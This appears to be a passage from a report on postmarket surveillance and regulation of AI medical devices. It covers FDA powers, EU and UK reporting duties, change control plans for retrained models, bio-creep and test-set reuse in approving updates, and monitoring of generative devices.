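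The timing of recalls suggests that drift rarely leads to one. Lee and colleagues estimated that 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year, 93.5% in their first three years and 91.8% in their first five. The chance of a first recall was about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year in the second and third, and 0.9% a year in the fourth and fifth. If software that gradually became out of date were often recalled, this rate should rise with age, or at least fall more slowly. The pattern fits faults that were present at launch and found through use. The studies of live systems described earlier make it hard to believe the other possible explanation, that software rarely deteriorates with age.

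Researchers in Michigan checked hospital records and found how many sepsis patients the first version of Epic's model had missed. Waiting for complaints would not have produced that count.

### Studies that the FDA can order

The FDA has stronger powers than collecting reports, but they apply to few AI devices. It can require further study as a condition of premarket approval, but only 21 of the AI authorizations up to June 2026 were premarket approvals.

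For devices of moderate risk, the FDA can set special controls, requirements for a whole category of device. By law these can include surveillance after launch or a patient registry. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it writes special controls for the new category that later devices must also meet. De Novo grants for AI devices and later clearances in their categories account for 221 authorizations, or 14% of the total for AI devices. The controls mostly concern labelling and testing before sale. One exception is DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses an algorithm to help doctors assess skin lesions for cancer. The FDA authorized it in January 2024 and required further testing after launch in patient groups that the original studies had barely covered.

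Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order surveillance of a device at clearance or any later time. The FDA defines such surveillance as "active, systematic, scientifically valid collection, analysis, and interpretation of data". MAUDE falls far short of this standard. The device must be of moderate or high risk and meet one of four criteria: its failure would probably have serious health consequences, many children are likely to use it, it stays in the body for more than a year, or it sustains life outside a hospital or similar facility. A sepsis alarm could meet the first criterion. Unless the device is for children or the maker agrees to a longer period, the agency can require forward-looking surveillance for at most three years, though drift can continue after that.

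The FDA uses this power sparingly. In April 2026 its *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 22 active orders for devices of all kinds. Even if each one concerned a different AI device, they would cover less than 2% of AI authorizations. JD Supra's *Unpacking Averages*, an analysis of the database, found that makers had completed surprisingly few studies of any kind, and that the FDA had terminated many of a large group of 2011 orders for orthopaedic devices and merged many others.

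*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes using section 522 for AI devices when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would need no new law and would spare the makers of reliable software extra surveillance. But the FDA would have difficulty identifying such concerns. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the agency decides where to order studies using sources such as adverse event reports, recalls, approval data and published research. Reports and recalls seldom reveal a gradual loss of accuracy, so the proposal would depend largely on outside researchers choosing to study the right product.

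### Registries and data networks

The FDA has therefore also tried to collect data on devices before anyone reports a problem. In 2016 it gave the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between government and industry, $3 million to set up a coordinating centre for a National Evaluation System for health Technology, according to Medtech Insight's *MDIC Snags $3m For FDA Real-World Evidence Coordinating Center*. The system was meant to use records and claims from a network of health systems both to support approvals and to track safety. Progress has been slow. GAO's *FDA Postmarket Surveillance of Medical Devices*, a 2024 report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes eight years of groundwork and a plan to begin active surveillance with two devices. It discusses two obstacles, funding and the difficulty of identifying devices in the data. Software is even harder to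 identify, because health records often lack its version number.

The American College of Radiology runs a registry for AI called Assess-AI. Participating sites submit the output of their imaging programs along with the radiologists' reports, and the registry shows each site how often the two agree and how the site compares with others. Because it covers scans that drew no complaint as well as those that did, the registry provides the denominator needed to calculate rates. Monitoring also takes little extra work, because radiologists already write a report on every scan.

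The radiologist's reading is an imperfect reference standard, however, especially when the radiologist has seen the program's output. Suppose 100 scans show a brain bleed and the program flags 80 of them. If radiologists confirm all 80 but, reassured by the absence of an alert, overlook 10 of the other 20, the registry will record 90 bleeds and the program's sensitivity will appear to be 89% instead of 80%. The registry is better at detecting changes in performance than at measuring accuracy. If a new scanner made the program miss more bleeds that radiologists still caught, agreement between the two would fall at that site.

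On 30 September 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA asked for public comment on how people measure the performance of AI devices in use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers metrics, data sources, the effect of users' behaviour, what should trigger a closer look, and what should count as a decline in performance. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in wide clinical use. The request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new rules, and the FDA's final guidance on real-world evidence, issued eleven weeks later, did not settle these questions.

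The replies, due by 1 December 2025, disagreed about whether makers need new duties. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association asked for risk-based standards for how vendors and developers monitor devices after deployment. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports the opposite view, shared by the manufacturer Olympus, that the FDA's quality rules already require makers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. These duties exist, but a system that starts with complaints will miss the errors that MAUDE misses. The hospitals' position also has a weakness, because vendors can't measure sensitivity unless hospitals share their patients' diagnoses.

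### The ECRI contract

The FDA has since hired an outside organization to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, announced the contract on 3 December 2026. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said at a conference on 18 November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. He did not give the contract's value, a timetable or the names of any hospitals.

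According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary by a physician, ECRI will recruit an advisory group of hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data from deployed devices, and publish the results on public dashboards. If the hospitals start collecting data only when recruitment ends, the first full year of data will be complete in spring 2028.

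Public figures on named products from several hospitals would be a clear advance on MAUDE. Their value will depend on decisions that ECRI has yet to announce, most importantly whether hospitals will check a sample of unflagged patients. Without that check, the dashboards can't show how many ill patients each program misses. Hospitals that volunteer are likely to have good data teams and maintain their software well, so the results may be better than those at a typical hospital.

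ECRI also collects voluntary reports, and in August 2026 it asked clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced a risk. It investigates these reports and shares its findings with the people who submitted them. Its threshold is lower than the FDA's because no serious injury is required, and reports can cover tools that fall outside the legal definition of a device. The reports still depend on somebody noticing a problem, and they don't include a count of how often the tools are used, so they can't be used to calculate incident rates.

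### Duties in the EU and Britain

European law requires more of medical device manufacturers after launch than US law does. The table compares their main duties. Great Britain tightened its rules on 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows EU rules.

| | United States | EU | Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health | Same as the EU |
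| Regular reports on the device in use | Yearly after premarket approval, otherwise only under an FDA order | Every one or two years for devices above the lowest risk class | Similar to the EU |
| Duty to report a rising trend in minor incidents | No general duty | Yes | Yes |

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, every maker needs a plan for collecting data on its device in use, including clinical follow-up or a justification for leaving it out. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment is above the lowest risk class, so its maker must also write regular safety reports. These include the number of devices sold and an estimate of how many patients they have been used on, which supplies the denominator that MAUDE lacks. The maker must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in minor incidents. This is the closest any of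 these rules comes to an alarm based on pooled data, but it still depends on someone noticing the incidents.

The public sees little of this information. Makers send the safety reports to regulators or to notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices in the EU. *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose* reports that the EU has only partly implemented its transparency rules, so even the clinical evidence for high-risk implants may be unavailable to the public. Researchers can download every public report in MAUDE, the US database, but Ren and colleagues had to gather European notices from 18 national websites.

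In Great Britain, older classification rules still place much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers have lighter reporting duties. The 2025 reporting rules therefore require the least from makers of some of the products for which regular performance data would be most useful.

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these device rules. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and requires organizations that use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Medical device makers may combine this monitoring with the plan they already need. But an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, *The National Law Review* reported that month.

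The European Commission has also proposed a reform of the device regulation under which most of these duties would not apply directly to medical devices. At present, makers' clinical data must come from clinical investigations, peer-reviewed literature or surveillance after launch. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the proposal would also accept published studies that have not been peer reviewed and make it easier to rely on non-clinical data alone, such as computer simulations. The article welcomes this flexibility for AI but questions whether the resulting evidence would be strong enough to protect patients, particularly for higher-risk devices. If makers needed less clinical evidence before launch, surveillance would have to find more of the faults.

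## Updating software that learns and judging each new version

The evidence behind an FDA authorization describes one version of a device. Each time the maker retrains a learning system, the result is a new version that may be better or worse than the last and that no clinician has yet used on a patient.

In the worked example, when 2% of patients are ill, a hospital that sees 100 patients a week collects about 26 confirmed cases in a quarter. If the maker releases a new version every quarter, the hospital will have only about 26 cases on each version, but it needs 109 to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. If the hospital investigates whenever a version misses nine or more of its 26 ill patients, it will investigate a version whose sensitivity is still 80% only 6% of the time, but it will catch one whose sensitivity has fallen to 70% only 37% of the time.

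Five such hospitals running the same version would collect 130 cases a quarter, which is enough. A maker can also test a new version on stored records in an afternoon, before any patient depends on it, and regulators rely heavily on such tests when they consider updates. The extreme case is a system that adjusts itself after every patient, because each version would be used on only one patient. As of November 2024, the FDA had authorized no device that learns continuously, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate.

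### The predetermined change control plan

The maker of an authorized device normally needs a new submission to retrain it if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews the intended changes and the method for testing them when it reviews the device. The maker then runs the tests itself and can release, without another submission, each new version that passes.

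Congress gave these plans a legal basis on 29 December 2022, in the same act that told the FDA to revise its guidance on real-world evidence. *21 U.S.C. § 360e-4 Predetermined Change Control Plans For Devices* (2023) lets the maker of a device with premarket approval make changes consistent with an approved plan without filing a supplement. The FDA may also clear a plan for a 510(k) device, but only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, so a sponsor can't get a weak first version onto the market by promising to improve it through retraining.

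The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI software in April 2023 and a final version on 4 December 2024, which it reissued in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). These plans are optional and have three parts. FDA slides on the guidance describe an authorized plan as a technological characteristic of the device, so a maker who rewrites the plan has changed the device and will generally need a new submission.

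| Part | What the sponsor sets out | For the hospital's program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes, whether people or software will make them, and whether every site gets the same version | Retrain every quarter on new records, with the same inputs and the same kind of patients |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Test on ill and healthy patients whom the model has never seen, and release only if sensitivity and specificity both pass |
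| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together, compared with the unmodified device | More false alarms on the ward with complicated cases, and how the tests would reveal them |

Changes under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use, and the FDA generally expects them not to change the patients or conditions on the label. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency gave the example of a hypothetical intensive care alarm that detects the onset of physiological instability. The maker's plan covers retraining to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity, so the maker can release a retrained version that does this. Further analysis then shows that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The maker can't advertise this under the plan, because prediction is a new claim and needs its own review.

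If a new version fails its tests, the maker should not release it. A maker that releases a version the plan doesn't cover is selling a device without authorization. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider described them in the original one.

### Plans in practice

The FDA was authorizing plans before the statute existed, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first to 2020. In February of that year, the agency granted a De Novo request for Caption Guidance, which shows a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart, and highlighted the maker's plan for later changes. The special controls for the new product category require makers of later devices in it to have a protocol that states how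 large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and gives the measures and pass marks for testing smaller changes.

Caption Guidance also shows the limits of testing on stored data. Narang and colleagues reported in 2021 that eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and that 98.8% of the scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. No maker could repeat such a study every time it retrained its software. It can run a new version on stored scans, but these don't show how a nurse would have moved the probe under different instructions. Plans therefore work better for software that analyzes data already collected than for software that guides the user in collecting it.

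Few devices seem to have a plan. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices does not show which ones do, so counting them means looking up each device. Outside tallies up to 2025 found dozens, which would be a few per cent of the AI devices authorized by then. The share among new clearances is probably higher and rising. Because so few plans are in force and manufacturers do not have to publish test results for each update, there is little public evidence on how well versions released under a plan perform.

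### The draft guidance on the life cycle

The guidance on plans applies only to makers who intend to change their AI. In January 2025 the FDA published a broader draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what any sponsor of an AI device should submit and how to manage the device afterwards. Sponsors would describe the model, the sources of its training and test data, its performance in different groups of patients, and how they intend to find and respond to changes in performance after launch.

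That last recommendation partly fills the gap in the agency's guidance on real-world evidence, but it is not yet in force. In October 2026 the FDA put the document among its top priorities to finalize during fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Until the FDA finalizes it, sponsors have only draft advice on how to monitor an AI device, although the advice on how to change one is final.

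### Losing ten points in steps of two

A maker that tests a new version usually asks whether it is not much worse than the old one, since an update may bring other benefits, such as fewer false alarms. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of three percentage points, the rule is:

Release if d − 1.645 × SE > −3

Here d is the new version's sensitivity minus the old one's, in percentage points, and SE is the standard error of d. The constant keeps the chance of releasing a version whose true sensitivity is three points lower at or below 5%.

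Suppose the maker has records of 10,000 ill patients. The new version misses 400 whom the old one caught and catches 200 whom the old one missed, so d is −2. Because both versions scored the same patients, only the 600 on whom they disagree add to the uncertainty, and SE is about 0.24. The left side of the rule comes to −2.4, so the update passes. If four more updates pass with the same loss, each compared with the version before it, the program loses ten points of sensitivity in total.

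| Version | Sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | | |
| Update 1 | 78% | −2, passes | −2, passes |
| Update 2 | 76% | −2, passes | −4, fails |
| Update 3 | 74% | −2, passes | −6, fails |
| Update 4 | 72% | −2, passes | −8, fails |
| Update 5 | 70% | −2, passes | −10, fails |

A program can go from missing 20 of every 100 ill patients to missing 30, even if every decision to release an update followed the rule. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It arises in trials that compare each new drug with the last one instead of with the best. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon applied the concept to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple release rules that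 didn't control errors over the whole series of updates.

More real-world data make this problem worse unless the maker changes the comparison. A version that is truly two points worse than the last would pass the test about 23% of the time with 500 ill patients, 57% with 2,000 and 99% with 10,000. The rule requires only that the loss be under three points, and a larger sample shows this more reliably.

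The obvious remedy for creep is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. The FDA's guidance is consistent with this, because the impact assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one. The U.S. Code also limits the spread of creep between products, because only the version that the FDA reviewed can serve as a predicate. A competitor therefore can't claim equivalence to a later update unless the maker gets a new 510(k) for it, which makes the update an ordinary cleared device and a possible predicate.

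Comparing a new version with the original can also mislead if drift has made the original less accurate. If the original's sensitivity on current patients has fallen to 70%, a new version at 72% looks like an improvement, even though the sponsor originally reported 80%. An update plan therefore needs a fixed minimum performance as well as a comparison with the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the errors that remain even when each test is sound. If a maker submits 20 unacceptable versions and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one is approved. Their policies therefore limit bad approvals over the whole series of versions. One method they use, alpha-investing, gives the maker a budget of permitted error that shrinks with each test and grows after a success. The policies kept bad approvals under control without greatly slowing good ones, in a setting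 where patients and data sources stayed constant, which they don't in real hospitals.

### Using one test set again and again

Confirmed diagnoses are expensive, so a maker will want to keep a good test set and use it for every update. If it tries many candidate versions and releases the one with the best score, the score is partly luck. Suppose all the candidates have a true sensitivity of 80% and their errors are independent. The best of them will score, on average:

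| Candidates tried | 500 ill patients in the test set | 10,000 ill patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.0% |

Successive versions of one program make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but still large enough to hide a decline. With 500 ill patients, the best of 20 candidates that all have a true sensitivity of 78% would score about 81%, and the maker would report an improvement over the previous version's 80%. A large test set nearly removes this chance inflation, but it also makes a series of small losses easier to approve.

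The harm is greater when developers learn from the results. An engineer who sees which patients the program missed will adjust it for similar patients, and its next score on the same test will partly reflect how well it fits that test.

Using new data for every update avoids the problem. A hospital that sees 26 cases a quarter would need almost five years to collect 500, but 20 such hospitals could do it in one quarter if they all confirmed diagnoses in the same way.

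Reusing a test set a limited number of times takes fewer patients than collecting a new set for each version. Suppose the maker wants an 80% chance of passing a version with 80% sensitivity, and no more than a 5% chance of passing one with 70%. A single test takes about 120 ill patients. If the maker chooses ten candidates in advance and divides the 5% equally between them, it needs about 230 ill patients. If it instead designs each of the ten after learning whether the last one passed, it could end up testing any of up to 1,023 candidates (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 512). Dividing the 5% among all of them takes about 450 ill patients.

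This arithmetic works only if the maker learns only whether each version passed or failed, so someone else should hold the test set. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng and colleagues, including FDA scientists, later developed less conservative corrections that use the similarity between successive versions.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described in *Science* in 2015, allows far more queries. Developers query the test set only through a program, which compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the test data. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with a little random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which the developers need a new test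 set.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on data with no pattern to find, where true accuracy was 50%. Ordinary reuse of the test set produced an apparent accuracy of about 63%, while the reusable holdout gave accurate estimates. Gossmann and colleagues at the FDA adapted the method to the AUROC and found that it greatly reduced the inflation but made the scores slightly less precise. The method protects best when the test set is large, so it is less useful for rare illnesses.

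### When each hospital gets its own version

A sponsor's plan can provide for one update everywhere or for versions that adapt to each site. A version tuned to one hospital's patients and laboratory should perform better there, but local versions prevent pooling cases across hospitals, which is the main way of collecting enough evidence. Ten hospitals with their own quarterly versions would produce 40 versions a year, each with about 26 confirmed cases, and nobody could pool those cases as if they came from one program.

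The maker can instead test the retraining procedure. It applies the same procedure at, say, 20 hospitals and counts how many of the resulting versions meet the performance floor on their own hospital's stored records. If 19 do, the procedure works at an estimated 95% of hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 99%. This estimate is for hospitals in general, so each hospital still has to check its own version.

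The American Hospital Association warned the FDA in late 2025 that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, according to the trade site MedTech Dive. Large academic centres have the staff, and some build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that such centres develop and use. He would not regulate these models as commercial devices, but he would not leave them unregulated either. Such rules would have to settle who confirms that each local version is safe, a question that local updates to commercial products also raise.

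### Going back to an earlier version

If a new version performs badly, the quickest remedy is usually to restore the old one. This remains a legal option for 510(k) devices, since the FDA can clear a plan for changes only if the original device is safe and effective without them. A maker that restores an old version to protect patients may still have to handle this as a recall, because the FDA counts corrections as recalls.

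To restore an earlier version, the maker must have saved the model, its thresholds and the code that prepares its inputs, and the hospital's data must still fit them. If the laboratory has renamed a test since the last release, the old version may run with a missing input. The evidence for the old version comes from an earlier period, and drift may have weakened it since.

Keeping the old version running silently solves most of this problem, because staff can compare both versions on the same patients, including ill patients whom the old version flagged and the new one missed. At some hospitals, the first version of Epic's sepsis model kept producing scores in the background while the second was in use.

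Restoring an earlier version that still works does little harm, so a hospital can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to switch the program off. If it restored the earlier version after eight missed cases out of 26 instead of nine, it would replace a sound version 13% of the time, up from 6%, but it would also replace a version with 70% sensitivity 54% of the time, up from 37%.

### When a supplier changes the model

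Many medical products that generate text rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and usually hosts. If the supplier changes or retires that model, the medical product changes too, even though its maker did nothing and may not know. In questions to its digital health advisory committee in November 2024, the FDA noted that foundation models will change over time and that little may be known about their training data.

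Few authorized devices generate text. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, describes one borderline case. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk with the patient and a fixed protocol to make the medical decisions, so whether it counts as a generative device depends on which part is considered.

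On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency suggests judging risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before launch, a product would pass standard tests (benchmarks) and then undergo some confirmation with real or realistic clinical cases. The FDA would assess the finished product, because its instructions, safeguards and document search all affect its behaviour and a supplier's test results don't cover them.

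In the paper, the FDA describes three ways to monitor a product after launch, which the law firm WSGR outlines. The weaknesses in the table follow from the problems with updates and drift already described.

| Approach | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model | A change by the supplier | Changes in patients or in what users ask |
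| Having independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs | Plausible text that is wrong | Rare errors |
| Analysing inputs and components for drift | New kinds of patients or data | Harm that occurs without a visible shift |

Repeating the benchmarks can be a very fast way to detect a change, and Innolitics proposes running them nightly. Suppose a product normally gets 90% of 500 stored cases right, and an unannounced update cuts this to 85%. With an alarm at three standard deviations below normal, a single run would detect the drop about three times in four, and the next night's run would probably catch most of the rest. This is much faster than live monitoring of a sepsis alarm, because the stored cases already have answers. But reusing a test set is a bigger problem here, since public benchmarks may have ended up in the supplier's training data. The FDA asks whether independent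 bodies could keep test sets secret.

Clinician review covers actual use but needs large samples. If one output in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, clinicians who review 200 outputs in a month have an 18% chance of seeing one. They would need to review about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents acting as supervisors could do some of this review, and who would evaluate those agents.

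Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the controls the FDA is considering for changes. They range from a note in the device maker's quality records to advance FDA authorization, with change control plans as one option in between. A plan is hard to write for updates to a supplier's model, because the device maker has to describe changes that another company will decide on. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would help. The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, including its commitments to notify customers of updates. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to volunteer this information.

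Existing quality rules require a maker to verify its product again when it changes the design, but Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a generative product can drift without any discrete change that would trigger this duty. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry out some of its ideas on monitoring, and the agency did not address its legal authority in its paper.

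### What companies, clinicians and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports the two measures of risk but doesn't want them to become a new classification system. It warns that sharp category lines would lead companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It also prefers tests of specific clinical tasks to a general finding of "competency", and asks for examples of when silent running would be enough evidence.

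Many of the same groups had stated their positions on monitoring more clearly in their responses to the FDA's 2025 request on measuring AI devices in use. AdvaMed, a trade association for device companies, told the agency that duplicative requirements would put safety and innovation at risk. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models might need no monitoring after launch, while models that update themselves might need special measures.

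Locked systems need checks for drift. The four that Kopanitsa followed all got worse within two years. Systems that learn need additional checks for the errors that updates introduce.

The American College of Surgeons supported monitoring and wanted vendors to do it. Patients asked for things neither side had offered. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group, listed burdens that performance figures don't measure, such as extra visits and confusion about a changed care plan. Dan Noyes, who lives with a chronic illness, asked that companies tell patients when a model is updated. This would be easy to add to a change control plan, which already has to cover how the sponsor will inform users.

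The FDA lists a draft guidance on generative devices among its priorities for fiscal 2027. If the draft appears in September 2027 and takes 20 months to finalize, as the guidance on change control plans did, the final version will come in mid-2029. Covington points out that FDA policy emerged from individual decisions, such as those on the first change control plans, while makers of earlier AI devices waited for formal guidance.

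### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before launch

In the most contested passage of the discussion paper, the FDA considers whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after launch. The dispute extends beyond generative products because the precertification and TEMPO pilots are based on a similar trade.

Since 2024, Innolitics has argued for accepting less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, a change it would gain from. It argues that a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and that a small company has to pay for the study before earning anything. Monitoring covers the versions in use and the patients they are used on, and it can find failures that nobody thought to test for. The argument is strongest for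 products that accept any question, because no study before launch can cover every input. Monitoring can also cover many more ill patients. The median AI device with a reported study size was tested on 300 patients, perhaps 30 of them ill. If 100 hospitals adopt a program and each sees two ill patients a week, the program will be used on 200 ill patients a week.

The first objection to the trade is that those cases count only if somebody confirms the diagnoses. Suppose the program's true sensitivity is 70% instead of the claimed 80%, and only five of the 100 hospitals check unflagged patients. Those five would need 11 weeks to collect the required 109 cases, and the last diagnoses might take another four weeks to become final. In those 15 weeks the 100 hospitals would treat 3,000 ill patients, and the program would miss 300 more of them than it would at the claimed sensitivity. If no hospital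 checked, the shortfall could continue for years.

The FDA also has less leverage once a device is on sale. It can refuse authorization because evidence is missing, but to remove a product it has to show that something is wrong. Its power to order studies of 510(k) devices is narrow, and it rarely uses it. Makers also have less reason to look for problems once their product is on the market. Kayla Cristales, an attorney quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies for updates. The FDA seems to share some of these doubts. Lenz notes that existing guidance allows data gathered after launch to settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

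The two sides disagree mainly about whether monitoring would be reliable enough, and that can differ from product to product. When users see an error at once, as with a clumsy summary of a letter the doctor has just read, use is a fair test and the harm is small. With a sepsis alarm, the dangerous errors are silent, and lighter review would remove the only stage where someone is certain to count them.

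Silent running reduces the conflict for both kinds of product. If 50 hospitals ran a new version in the background, with its output hidden, and confirmed who was ill, they would collect 109 cases in just over a week, plus the time for the diagnoses to become final. No patient's care would depend on the untested version. The FDA lists this among its options for confirming performance before launch. The main cost is installing the software at sites that don't yet benefit from it, which a small company may find as hard to fund as a trial. Silent running also can't show how clinicians and patients respond to the output, which is the most important question for a product that talks to patients.
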